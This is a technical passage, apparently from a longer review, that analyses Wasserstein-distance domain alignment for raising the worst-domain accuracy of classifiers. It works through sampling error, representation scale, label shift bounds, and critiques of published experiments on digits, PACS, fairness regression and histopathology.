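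W(P, Q) ≤ W(sample of P, sample of Q) + D · √(½ · log(1/δ) · (1/N_P + 1/N_Q))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This holds for any sample size and any number of dimensions. For a diameter of 15, 1,000 examples per domain and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.82. The examples need true labels, and they must be new ones that played no part in training the feature extractor.

The number of dimensions still matters, because it determines how far the sample distance exceeds the true one. According to a result that Mallasto and colleagues cite from Weed and Bach, the error of the sample distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Leaving out constant factors, this is much slower than 1/√N:

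| Examples per domain | 1/√N | N^(−1/d), 10 dimensions | N^(−1/d), 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 60,000 | 0.004 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

In d dimensions, halving the error in the estimated distance takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times when d is ten. In a hundred dimensions, the whole MNIST training set would give an estimate hardly better than one from 1,000 images. Real representations may need fewer examples, because they often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Korotin and colleagues suggest this as one reason their image pairs were easier than some of their 128-dimensional pairs.

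### Small batches

The excess is larger still in the small batches that networks train on. Suppose two domains are identical, each with half its representations at 0 and half at 3, so the true distance between them is zero. If we draw two examples from each, the average distance between the batches is 1.125. With 64 examples from each, it is 0.21.

A critic that is kept from batch to batch largely avoids this error. While the critic is fixed, its average estimate over many batches equals its estimate on the full data. In the MNIST experiment of Mallasto and colleagues, the gradient-penalty critic gave an estimate of 4.25 on batches of 64 and 4.21 on the full sets. The c-transform, which recomputes part of its estimate for each batch, gave 13.87 on the batches and 12.64 on the full sets.

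Methods that solve for a new transport plan in every batch, such as DeepJDOT, are subject to the full error. Korotin and colleagues found that this approach was accurate in low dimensions but greatly overestimated the distance in high ones, where its directions were almost useless. The error can also distort the training objective. In the example with identical domains, moving the two clusters closer together reduces the batch distance, so minimising it would merge them even though the domains already match. If the clusters were different digits, the classification loss would have to keep them apart.

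Comparing the domains class by class gives each comparison fewer examples. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) computes a transport plan for each class and pair of domains within a batch, even if a domain has only one image of the class. With one image from each domain, the estimate is the squared distance between the two representations. Even when the domains are identical, this estimate averages twice the variance of the class, so the loss always pulls a class towards a single point. Tighter classes may make classification easier, but the loss no longer measures only the difference between domains.

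That method uses entropic transport, which penalizes concentrated plans and so spreads each point's mass over several destinations. With a suitable amount of blur, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, according to results by Genevay and others that Mallasto and colleagues cite. In their MNIST experiment, a strongly blurred version gave 17.20 on batches and 16.95 on the full sets, so batch size made little difference. However, both values were about a fifth above the solver's value for the blurred distance, 14.22. Blur also makes the distance from a distribution to itself greater than zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each domain's blurred distance to itself.

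Sliced Wasserstein distances avoid high-dimensional computation by projecting both domains onto random lines and averaging the distances along them. On a line, the best plan for two samples of equal size matches the points in order, so finding it only requires sorting. But projection can only shorten distances, so a sliced distance is never larger than the full one. If two domains in 100 dimensions differ only by a shift of length 1, the sliced distance is about 0.08. A low sliced distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small risk gap, and neither does a low estimate from a critic.

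### The scale of the representation

Even a perfect estimate can fall without any improvement in the classifier. In the two-point example, P has its points at (0, 0) and (4, 1), Q has its points at (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the classifier is f(z) = z/4. If the feature extractor divides every z by 10 and the classifier multiplies its input by 10 to compensate, all predictions stay the same:

| z divided by | Joint distance | Classifier's Lipschitz constant λ | Bound on the risk gap | Risk gap |
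|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.031 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.269 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

The bound still holds because λ rises as the distance falls. But the training objective includes only the distance, so a network can lower the objective by shrinking its representation without narrowing the risk gap.

One solution is to cap λ. If λ could not exceed 0.25 in the example, dividing z by 10 would limit the variation in the classifier's outputs to 0.1 and raise the classification loss. Andéol and colleagues mention this option, but in their main digit experiment they fixed the scale of the representation instead. They pooled the representations from both domains, computed the distances between pairs, and compared the histogram of these distances with a fixed target, a mixture of two bell curves. One curve, centred on 5 with a tenth of the weight, represents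 pairs of the same digit. The other, centred on 15 with nine tenths of the weight, represents pairs of different digits. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the histogram and the target, which is easy to compute because both are one-dimensional.

The researchers acknowledge two side effects. The target is based on ten equally common digits whose clusters are all the same distance apart, which is not true of SVHN. Suppose one digit made up 28% of the images and the other nine 8% each. Then 13.6% of random pairs would show the same digit, but the target has only 10% of pairs close together, so the penalty would push some images of the same digit apart.

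The penalty also has part of the critic's effect, because it encourages the domains to merge. If the MNIST and SVHN images of each digit formed separate clusters, there would be 20 clusters, and only 5% of pairs would be close instead of 10%. This effect is present even in the network without a critic, which makes the comparison between networks harder to interpret. Since the histogram doesn't use labels, the penalty would be just as low if the ones of MNIST merged with the sevens of SVHN.

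Controlling the scale may have had a large effect on the reported distances. In the preprint's first digit experiment, which used no such penalty, Andéol and colleagues measured a joint distance 33% lower with a joint critic (10.98) than without a critic (16.51). In the journal version, which used the penalty, the distance was 14% lower (3.36 compared with 3.92). The two experiments also used different networks and numbers of labels, so we can't attribute the whole difference to scale, but the preprint's distances could have fallen partly because the representation shrank.

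None of the results tables include the distance between two samples from the same domain, which would be useful to know. Images of the same digit are about 5 apart, so sampling alone could account for much of the 3.36.

### The balance between features and labels

The scale of the representations also determines how much the labels count in the joint distance. Two different labels are 1.41 apart, so if two images have representations 15 apart, giving them different labels increases their distance only to 15.07. The joint distance exceeds the marginal distance by at most 1.41, because we can take the best plan for the representations and change labels wherever necessary. Likewise, a joint critic's output can change by at most 1.41 when only the label changes.

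We can make labels count for more by multiplying the label vectors by a weight t. The proof of the bound on the risk gap still works, with one change to the factor in front of the distance:

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ κ√(λ² + 1/t²) · W_t(P, Q),

where W_t is the joint distance with weighted labels. In the two-point example with Q's labels swapped, the cheapest plan changes every label at t = 1, but once t exceeds 2.83, it is cheaper to keep the labels and move each point by 3. At t = 10, the bound is 0.81, compared with 1.46 before, and the true gap is 0.75. As with the weighted cost discussed earlier, reducing the distance now moves representations in the right direction. Dividing z by 10 would have the same effect, because only the relative size of features and labels matters.

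A large weight is a problem when the domains differ in class frequency. If tumours appear in 30% of one hospital's slides and 10% of another's, at least 20% of the mass has to change its label. At t = 10 this adds at least 0.2 × 14.1 = 2.8 to the distance, and no feature extractor can remove it.

The per-class critics in the preprint forbid label changes, which amounts to an infinite weight. Andéol and colleagues measured a joint distance of 5.50 with these critics and 10.98 with a single joint critic. They were surprised that minimising an upper bound on the distance reduced it more than minimising the distance directly. They suggest that separate critics make it easier to train the classifier and the critics together. However, nothing fixed the scale in this experiment, so shrinkage may have contributed to the difference.

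### Attributing the distance to features

We can't tell from a Wasserstein distance alone which features make two domains differ. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) introduced WaX, which divides the distance among the features. WaX solves for the optimal plan, then keeps it fixed. Each pair of points in the plan contributes the mass moved between them times the distance between them. For the 1-Wasserstein distance with straight-line distances, WaX divides this contribution among the features in proportion to their squared differences. If a pair differs by 3 in one feature and 4 in another, its distance is 5, of which the first feature receives 5 × 9/25 = 1.8 and the second 5 × 16/25 = 3.2. Summed over all pairs, the features' shares of the contributions add up to the Wasserstein distance.

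By the same rule, for a pair with different labels and representations 15 apart, the labels would contribute only 0.13 to the total distance of 15.07.

To test WaX, Naumann and colleagues used images of the same tissue samples with different stains. Since they knew which images belonged together, they could calculate how much each feature of a model's representation changed. They then ran WaX without the pairing. For three pathology models, its attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 with the true changes, compared with 0.77 to 0.96 for a simple comparison of feature averages. WaX did less well on electricity data recorded at different times of day, where giving every feature an equal share was slightly more accurate. Both tests used the 2-Wasserstein distance.

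Naumann and colleagues also used the attributions to remove features. They used photographs of ten kinds of object from four domains and computed representations with six pretrained networks. They scored each feature by dividing its share of the distance by a power of its spread, then removed features starting with the highest scores. A simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest source image became more accurate on the target domain. This experiment tested domain adaptation, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on the source domain suffered.

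Removing a feature that carries no information about the label is harmless. In the earlier example, the two hospitals differ only in one coordinate, which is always 0 at one and 10 at the other. WaX would assign the whole distance of 10 to that coordinate, and deleting it would make the domains identical. But a feature can differ between domains and still help to separate the classes within each one. Attributing the marginal distance to features does not show which of them are useful in this way, so anyone who removes features based on it needs to check the accuracy on every domain afterwards.

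## What experiments found about minimum accuracy

Andéol and colleagues tested their method on digits, office photographs and PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. There were no established methods for domain invariance to compare it with, so they compared it with versions that had parts removed. Each test used a network trained with their critic, one with a marginal critic and one with no critic. The classifier always had two layers, and the critics had three layers with spectral normalisation.

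### Handwritten digits and house numbers

In the main digit test of the journal version, 1,000 images from each collection kept their labels. During training, the images were subject to small random shifts and colour changes. Andéol and colleagues report these accuracies, with SVHN always the worse-served domain:

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 98.9% | 90.2% | 3.92 |
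| Marginal critic | 97.5% | 91.5% | 3.43 |
| Joint critic | 97.5% | 91.5% | 3.36 |

Both critics raised the minimum accuracy, which was on SVHN, by 1.3 points. They lowered accuracy on MNIST by 1.4 points, more than doubling its error rate from 1.1% to 2.5%. The gap between the domains narrowed from 8.7 points to 6.0, but this figure alone overstates the benefit because slightly more than half of the narrowing came from worse results on MNIST.

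The joint critic had no advantage over the marginal critic in accuracy, and its distance was only 2% lower. Andéol and colleagues report that it had the highest average accuracy, 94.6%, but its accuracies of 97.5% and 91.5% average 94.5%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The network without a critic averaged 94.55%.

Neither version's text mentions repeated runs. SVHN's standard test set has 26,032 digits, so if the researchers used all of it, the choice of test images would affect each accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The choice of the 1,000 labelled images and the random starting weights could matter much more, and a single run can't show by how much.

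### Office photographs

The Office-Caltech collection shows ten kinds of object in four domains: Amazon product pictures, the Caltech image collection, photographs from a DSLR camera and webcam images. Andéol and colleagues used 200 labels per domain, or 100 for the small DSLR domain. They trained a separate network on each of the six pairs of domains, so each figure below is an average over three networks:

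| Network | Amazon | Caltech | DSLR | Webcam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90.63% | 84.27% | 93.75% | 98.31% | 91.74% |
| Marginal critic | 91.32% | 85.46% | 92.71% | 96.07% | 91.39% |
| Joint critic | 91.67% | 86.05% | 93.75% | 97.00% | 92.12% |

The joint critic did better than the marginal critic on all four domains. Compared with using no critic, it raised the two lowest accuracies, left DSLR unchanged and lowered accuracy on Webcam by 1.3 points.

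These differences are based on few images. The three Caltech figures match 284, 288 and 290 correct answers out of 337, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the network trained with the joint critic classified two more images correctly than the one with the marginal critic and six more than the one with no critic. The standard error of an accuracy of 85% on 337 images is about 1.9 points, slightly more than the joint critic's 1.8-point gain over no critic. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because the networks were tested on the same images, but the gain is still small. The smallest domain has only about 150 images in total, so a single test image there can change accuracy by two points.

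The lowest figure in each row is the average accuracy on Caltech of the three networks trained on it, so it isn't the minimum accuracy of any one classifier. The other three networks each had a worse-served domain too, and the averages don't show how accurate they were on that domain.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

The largest gains came on PACS, which has about 10,000 images of seven classes. Here 500 images per domain kept their labels. The journal version reports only accuracies, but in the preprint Andéol and colleagues also give the joint distance between each domain and the other three together, shown here in brackets:

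| Domain | No critic | Marginal critic | Andéol and colleagues' critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 84.03% (6.93) | 84.08% (6.77) | 77.15% (3.87) |
| Cartoon | 85.62% (9.64) | 87.07% (7.48) | 88.61% (5.06) |
| Photo | 78.74% (10.97) | 78.26% (9.18) | 83.41% (6.98) |
| Sketch | 60.45% (10.14) | 64.44% (9.93) | 71.52% (5.03) |
| Average | 77.21% (9.42) | 78.46% (8.34) | 80.18% (5.24) |

Minimum accuracy, which was always the accuracy on sketches, rose by 11 points compared with no critic and by 7 compared with the marginal critic. Average accuracy rose by 3 points. Most of the narrowing therefore came from real improvement, unlike in the digit test. But accuracy on Art fell by 7 points, and Andéol and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between Art and the other domains. This loss doesn't affect minimum accuracy, because Art still did better than Sketch, but someone who wanted to classify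 paintings would be better off without the critic.

The theory predicts that bringing a domain closer to the others limits the difference between its risk and theirs. If each percentage is the accuracy on the named domain, we can compare it with the mean accuracy on the other three:

| Domain | Difference without a critic | Difference with the critic | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 9.1 points above | 4.0 points below | −44% |
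| Cartoon | 11.2 points above | 11.3 points above | −48% |
| Photo | 2.0 points above | 4.3 points above | −36% |
| Sketch | 22.3 points below | 11.5 points below | −50% |

All four distances fell considerably, but the difference in accuracy shrank for only two domains. It stayed the same for Cartoon and grew for Photo. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but they show that the distance is a poor guide to which domains will gain. The marginal critic raised accuracy on Sketch by 4 points while lowering the distance for that domain by just 2%, so a gain didn't require a large fall in distance.

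The percentages may not mean this, because both versions describe them as accuracy for a "Domain vs. Rest" without defining the term. They may come from a single network trained with four critics, with each figure showing the network's accuracy on the named domain. The description of the critics and the remarks about Art fit this reading. But Andéol and colleagues also write of the best accuracy "in each scenario", which could mean that they trained four networks, each to align one domain with the rest. In that case, the lowest figure would not be the minimum accuracy of one classifier.

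### Which critic produced the gains

The preprint and the journal version attribute the same PACS accuracies to different critics. The preprint lists them in a row labelled "Ours". In it, Andéol and colleagues write that they left out the plain joint critic because it had done worse than every method in the table, in both accuracy and distance, so the row must refer to their other proposal, the per-class critic, which compares the domains separately for each class. The journal version lists the accuracies in a row labelled "Joint critic (Ours)" and describes only a single joint critic. Its text does not explain the new label.

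A reader of the journal version would conclude that a plain joint critic raised the minimum accuracy on PACS from 60% to 72%, but the preprint reports that this critic did worse than no critic. The discrepancy may come from naming, because the per-class critic also compares joint distributions and "joint critic" could refer to either one.

The preprint's first digit experiment is the only one that reports all the critics side by side. It used 3,000 labels per domain and a standard image network, ResNet-18:

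| Network | MNIST | SVHN | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 91.68% | 69.82% | 16.51 |
| Marginal critic | 96.31% | 79.00% | 12.39 |
| Joint critic | 96.54% | 78.60% | 10.98 |
| Per-class critic | 96.52% | 84.59% | 5.50 |

Every critic improved both domains here, so there was no levelling down. The plain joint critic had a lower distance than the marginal critic but a slightly lower minimum accuracy. The per-class critic beat the marginal one by 5.6 points, even though some digits are more common than others in SVHN, and such an imbalance can make the formula behind the per-class critic give an infinite distance.

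Compared with the marginal critic, the plain joint critic gave a minimum accuracy 0.4 points lower in the preprint's digit test, the same in the journal's digit test and 0.6 points higher on the office photographs. On PACS, according to the preprint, the joint critic did worse. These results give little reason to prefer a plain joint critic to a marginal one, despite the statement in the journal version's abstract that the proposed approach "systematically produces the highest minimum classification accuracy".

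This fits the theory, in which a joint critic with few labels measures little more than a marginal critic does, while a per-class critic gives labels much more influence. Andéol and colleagues expected the marginal and joint critics to perform similarly when one domain is a simple transformation of the other, and to differ more as the transformation gets larger. PACS would have been a good test of this prediction, but its results are not clearly labelled.

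### Gains without alignment

A second digit experiment shows how much a critic adds to a network that already makes good use of unlabelled images. With 3,000 labels per domain, Andéol and colleagues added the two losses mentioned earlier, conditional entropy minimisation and virtual adversarial training. They also trained a separate network on each domain. The accuracies are the same in both versions, and the distances come from the preprint:

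| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST alone, with the extra losses | 99.14% | – | – |
| SVHN alone, with the extra losses | – | 94.79% | – |
| Both domains | 98.76% | 87.33% | 3.12 |
| Both, with the extra losses | 99.29% | 91.86% | 3.11 |
| Both, with the extra losses and a critic | 99.26% | 92.75% | 0.78 |
| The same network after fine-tuning | 99.09% | 94.33% | 1.97 |

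Joint training reduced accuracy on SVHN but slightly improved it on MNIST, compared with training a separate network for each domain. The network trained only on SVHN was 2.9 points more accurate on SVHN than the network trained on both domains with the same extra losses.

The critic recovered 0.9 of those 2.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy on MNIST. Fine-tuning recovered another 1.6 points, using a final pass without the critic that gives SVHN's loss three times the weight of MNIST's. Together, the two steps closed 84% of the gap to the separate network.

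Fine-tuning also raised the joint distance from 0.78 to 1.97, so the larger gain in minimum accuracy came with less invariance. Two-dimensional maps of the representations in the preprint's supplement show the same pattern. The MNIST and SVHN images overlap much more after training with the critic than without it, and fine-tuning then reduces the overlap. Andéol and colleagues warn that this loss of invariance makes the representation less suitable for other tasks and for keeping an image's source confidential.

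The researchers fine-tuned only the network that had trained with the critic, so it is unclear whether the critic improved the final minimum accuracy. Training with it would have been useful preparation if the same extra pass had left the network without a critic at 93%, but would have contributed nothing if that network had also reached about 94%.

The two extra losses, neither of which compares the domains, did not change the joint distance but raised accuracy on SVHN by 4.5 points, five times as much as the critic did. Better use of unlabelled images evidently helped SVHN, the harder domain, more than MNIST, which had little room to improve.

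Two further comparisons between experiments also suggest that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of critic. In the preprint, ResNet-18 and a network called Conv-Large were trained on both domains with 3,000 labels each, no critic and no extra losses. Conv-Large reached 87.33% accuracy on SVHN, 17.5 points higher than ResNet-18's 69.82%. With the per-class critic, ResNet-18 reached 84.59%, still below Conv-Large without a critic.

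The other comparison concerns the penalty that fixes the scale of the representation. In the journal version's main test, Conv-Large without a critic was 90.2% accurate on SVHN with 1,000 labels per domain. In the second experiment, it was only 87.33% accurate with 3,000. Apart from the number of labels, the main difference in the reported set-ups is that the first network trained with the scale penalty, which has part of a critic's effect. If the penalty explains the result, it added at least about 3 points, more than twice the 1.3 points that the critics then added, and it may have left little room for them to improve accuracy.

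The distance of 0.78 is the smallest that Andéol and colleagues report, but it is still too large for the theory to guarantee much. At that distance, the bound allows a risk gap many times as large as the actual difference of 0.065 between the two error rates. Training here also used no scale penalty, so the distance may have fallen from 3.11 partly because the representation shrank. The case for alignment in these tests therefore depends almost entirely on the measured accuracies rather than the bound.

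### Colours in an invariant network

Andéol and colleagues tested whether a network with a domain-invariant representation ignores features peculiar to one domain. MNIST digits are white on black and SVHN digits come in many colours, so the network could have learned to rely only on shape. They tested Conv-Large on synthetic digits in the style of SVHN, varying the digit and its colours.

They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a network's prediction through its layers, dividing the prediction among the image's pixels and colour channels. From this they computed a response map, which treats the network as a simple weighted sum near that image and shows how strongly each pixel and colour counted for or against the prediction.

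The maps changed with the colours of the digit, showing that the network responded to the particular colours of the digit and background. It therefore still recognised features that occur only in SVHN, and used them to reach a representation in which SVHN and MNIST look alike. Andéol and colleagues found this somewhat counterintuitive, but a plausible reason is that the network has to work out which colour is the digit and which is the background to give a red 3 on green the same representation as a white 3 on black.

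The published maps show selected examples of this behaviour from two digit classes, so they don't measure how common it is. They do show that invariance in z need not extend to earlier layers. Anyone using the method to hide an image's source would therefore be safer sharing only z, because earlier layers may still reveal the domain.

### Predicting numbers for two groups of people

Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, used almost the same objective to predict numbers instead of classes. Their domains are two groups of people, and every example has a label. The training objective is

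minimise over Φ and f, maximise over g: mean squared error + w · |average of g(z, y) over group A − average of g(z, y) over group B|,

where the critic g again has a limited Lipschitz constant and w sets the weight of the alignment. Like Andéol and colleagues, they trained all the networks together with a gradient reversal layer.

Chi and colleagues arrived at this objective through a different bound on the risk gap, which has two terms. The first measures how much the label distribution differs between the groups, which no representation can change. The second measures how much the average prediction differs between members of the two groups who have the same true label. A network could shrink the second term by matching the groups' representations separately at each label, but this isn't practical when the label can be any number, so their method matches the joint distributions instead.

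They state a theorem that minimising the joint distance also matches the representations at every label. This holds if both groups have the same label distribution, because the joint distance can then reach zero, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose half of group A has label 0 and lies at z = 0, and the other half has label 1 and lies at z = 1. Everyone in group B has label 1, with half at z = 0 and half at z = 1. The joint distance is 0.5, and no representation can lower it, because half the labels must still change by 1. Yet the representations don't match at label 1, where all of group A but only half of group B lies at z = 1.

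The experiments covered five datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 a year | Men and women | 48,842 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends within two years | White and non-white | 6,172 |
| Communities and Crime | A community's rate of violent crime | At least 80% white, and others | 1,994 |
| Law School | Undergraduate grades | Men and women | 1,823 |
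| Medical Insurance | Annual medical costs | Men and women | 364 |

Chi and colleagues treated the two yes-or-no questions as predictions of 0 or 1. They removed records from the insurance data to create an imbalance, leaving 33 men and 331 women. Because they set aside 30% of the records for testing, they measured the error for men on only about ten people, so the gap in that dataset is very imprecise.

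Chi and colleagues averaged every result over ten random seeds, unlike Andéol and colleagues. They compared the Wasserstein critic with an ordinary discriminator, which predicts each person's group from z and the label, and with two earlier fairness methods. The critic and the discriminator, which both align the groups, narrowed the gap between the groups' errors the most in all five datasets. In four of them, they also best combined a small gap with a good overall fit. The Wasserstein critic was more reliable than the discriminator, which sometimes failed to narrow the gap on Adult, Crime and Insurance as its weight increased. Chi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

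Law School was the exception because the fit became much worse there, although the gap still shrank. Chi and colleagues suspect that the features are much noisier for one group than for the other. If so, a network can equalise the errors only by predicting worse for the group with the cleaner features.

In all five datasets, a heavier weight on the Wasserstein critic tended to lower both the gap and R², the share of the variation in the label that the predictions explain. A lower R² means a higher overall error. Chi and colleagues report R² and the gap but not the error of each group, so their results don't show whether the worse-served group benefited. Another of their theorems illustrates how a predictor can have a gap of zero and still be useless to everyone. If two groups have the same average label and the same average squared label, a predictor that gives everyone the same number has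 equal errors on both.

Narrowing the gap between groups' errors can still leave the worse-served group with a higher error, as happened with one of the comparison methods, bounded group loss. This method aims to keep every group's error below a set limit. On the crime data, moving from the loosest limit to the tightest narrowed the gap from 0.0238 to 0.0189 but lowered R² from 0.54 to 0.39. The crime rates, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the overall squared error rose by about 0.008. For the worse-served group, the narrower gap can have offset at most 0.005 of this rise, so that group's error rose by roughly 0.003 or more.

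The results for the other comparison method, which limits how well group membership can be predicted from the output, are less reliable. Its reported figures for Law School match those for Crime except for one digit, so one set is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the finding that alignment narrowed the gaps, but it weakens the comparison on Law School.

### Tissue slides from five hospitals

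Most later work on Wasserstein alignment deals with unlabelled or unseen domains, and few tests seem to report the lowest accuracy over the labelled training domains. One medical experiment comes close. In *Domain adaptation using optimal transport for invariant learning using histopathology datasets*, Falahkheirkhah, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find tumours in the tissue-slide dataset of Koh and colleagues, using labelled images from three hospitals and unlabelled images from a fourth. They also tested it on images from a fifth hospital, which were not used in training.

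Instead of a critic, they solved for a blurred transport plan between batches of representations from the labelled hospitals and the fourth hospital. The plan ignores labels, so it measures a marginal distance. They tried six weights for the transport loss, with four runs each. The standard deviations are in brackets:

| Weight of the transport loss | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
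| 0.00001 | 88.2% (1.1) | 79.9% (2.9) |
| 0.0001 | 88.2% (0.2) | 85.7% (1.1) |
| 0.001 | 87.1% (0.4) | 81.1% (1.9) |
| 0.01 | 88.2% (0.7) | 82.6% (1.2) |
| 0.1 | 89.1% (0.5) | 85.0% (1.9) |
| 1 | 71.2% (16.5) | 73.3% (15.0) |

Falahkheirkhah and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital. They compared the result with published figures for training on average loss, which were 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. By this comparison, the lower of the two accuracies rose by nearly 15 points.

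Most of that gain over the published figure probably comes from the network and its training settings, not from alignment. Accuracy at the fifth hospital was already 79.9% with a transport loss weight of 0.00001, which is too small to have had much effect. That leaves about 5 points for alignment, and even this is doubtful, because accuracy didn't rise steadily with the weight. At the fifth hospital, a weight of 0.0001 did as well as a weight of 0.1.

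At the largest weight, too much alignment sharply lowered average accuracy at both hospitals, and the very high standard deviations mean that the outcome depended heavily on the run. The hospitals' averages, 71.2% and 73.3%, were closer together than at any other weight, so this setting would rank best if judged only by the gap between them.

With the same network and data, the researchers also trained a discriminator that guesses the hospital from each image separately. This method reached 87.3% accuracy at the fourth hospital and 79.6% at the fifth, about the same as the transport loss at its smallest weight. Published figures for group DRO, which trains on the domain with the highest current loss, were 85.5% and 68.4%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, had the best published results, at 95.2% and 96.5%. As in the digit tests, a better network helped more than any method of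 alignment.

Falahkheirkhah and colleagues do not report accuracy at the three hospitals that supplied the labels, so we cannot tell from their results whether alignment lowered it, as it did for MNIST and for Art.

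## When matching the domains cannot help the worst one

Suppose 30% of the slides at Hospital A and 70% of those at Hospital B show a tumour, but each kind of tissue looks the same at both. This is label shift, a difference in how common each class is. A good classifier could label every slide correctly, predicting tumours in 30% of A's slides and 70% of B's. But if training matches the distributions of the two hospitals' representations, any classifier that uses only the representation z will predict tumours equally often at both, so it must get some slides wrong.

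### The cost of equal predictions

Zhao and Gordon proved how large these errors must be. Let p_A and p_B be the base rates, the true shares of positives, and let q be the share that the classifier calls positive in both domains. Each error changes the count of positives by at most one, so the error rate in a domain is at least the difference between q and its base rate. Therefore

error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|,

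and the higher error is at least half the difference in base rates. For the two hospitals, the errors add up to at least 40%, so at least one hospital has an error of 20% or more. A classifier can reach this limit with q = 50%, if it raises 20 false alarms per 100 slides at A and misses 20 tumours per 100 slides at B.

Every q between 30% and 70% allows the same total error of 40% across the two hospitals, so the weights in the average loss determine how the errors are split between them. If Hospital A supplies 90% of the training slides, the average error is lowest at q = 30%, where it is 4% overall but 40% at Hospital B.

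Partial matching has a cost too. If the classifier outputs a probability and has a Lipschitz constant of λ, its average output differs between the domains by at most λ times the marginal distance. For the absolute loss, the same argument gives

R(A) + R(B) ≥ |p_A − p_B| − λ · (marginal distance).

Suppose healthy slides lie at 0 and tumours at 4, and the classifier is f(z) = z/4. This classifier makes no errors. The marginal distance is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the right side is zero. If training halves the distance and λ stays the same, the two risks must add up to at least 0.2.

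Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound without a Lipschitz condition:

error_S + error_T ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_representations)².

Here S is the source, T is the target, and d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that ranges from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the representations do. When the base rates are 30% and 70% and the representations are identical, it gives a total error of at least 6%, while the simpler argument gives at least 40%.

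*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends this bound to any number of classes and shows that it still holds if the method matches z and the classifier's predictions together. The same kind of limit therefore applies to a joint critic that receives mostly predicted labels.

When base rates differ, better matching raises the lower limit on the total error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it will only increase the target error, but the actual error can still fall if it is well above that limit. Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained classifiers against a discriminator to adapt them between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a third digit dataset. In four adaptation tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy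 on the source kept rising.

### The floor under the joint distance

The joint distance can't fall to zero under label shift. Any plan that moves representation-label pairs also moves the labels, so the joint distance is at least the distance between the two label distributions. If the labels are the numbers 0 and 1, this lower bound is 0.4 for the two hospitals. The bound on the risk gap for the absolute loss is then also at least 0.4, even for a perfect classifier, which has no gap.

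A constant representation, with every slide at the same point, reaches this floor exactly, so only the supervised loss can prevent collapse.

Whether it does depends on its weight. The table below compares three representations under an objective that adds the joint distance to each hospital's cross-entropy, with all weights equal to one. The two classes are 4 apart unless the representation has collapsed:

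| Representation | Joint distance | Total cross-entropy | Objective | Error at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slide with its own class | 1.65 | about 0 | 1.65 | 0% and 0% |
| Half of each hospital's slides at each point | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 20% and 20% |
| Every slide at one point | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 30% and 70%, or the reverse |

The objective is lowest for the representation with 20% errors, although a perfect one is available. If the classes were 15 apart, the distance Andéol and colleagues aimed for between different digits, the perfect representation would score 6.0, which is worse than collapse. The perfect representation would be the best of the three only if the classification losses had a weight above 5.6.

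If nothing fixes the scale, the network can avoid this conflict by placing the classes 0.1 apart and making the classifier steeper. The joint distance is then 0.402 and the classifier makes no errors, but the critic has almost no influence on the result.

### Correcting for class frequency

One remedy is to reweight the classes when comparing the domains. In the example, each tumour slide from Hospital A would count 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times and each healthy slide 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times. After weighting, tumour slides make up 70% of A's total, as they do in B, and the perfect representation has a joint distance of zero.

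Tachet des Combes and colleagues applied this to domain adaptation, where the target has no labels. They estimate the target's class frequencies from how often the classifier predicts each class on the target and how often it confuses each pair of classes on the source. This works if each class has the same distribution of representations in both domains. For domain invariance, counting the labels is simpler, if they come from a random sample. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of a 30% share is about 1.4 percentage points.

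The researchers added class weights to a method that trains against a discriminator. They tested it on the original datasets and on versions from which they had removed 70% of the source images in half the classes:

| Task | Gain in target accuracy, original data | Gain with unbalanced source |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.75 points | 9.3 points |
| Synthetic to real images | 1.64 points | 7.33 points |
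| Office objects (Office-31) | 1.16 points | 6.43 points |
| Household and office objects (Office-Home) | 2.65 points | 5.58 points |

These figures are averages over five runs, each scored at its best test accuracy during training. That choice favours the unweighted method, whose accuracy declined later in training on the unbalanced digits. In a further test on those digits, using the true class frequencies, reweighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting only the discriminator's comparison raised it to 94.4%. The results support correcting the comparison for label shift, but they measure accuracy only on the target domain, so they don't show whether the lower of the two domains' accuracies improved.

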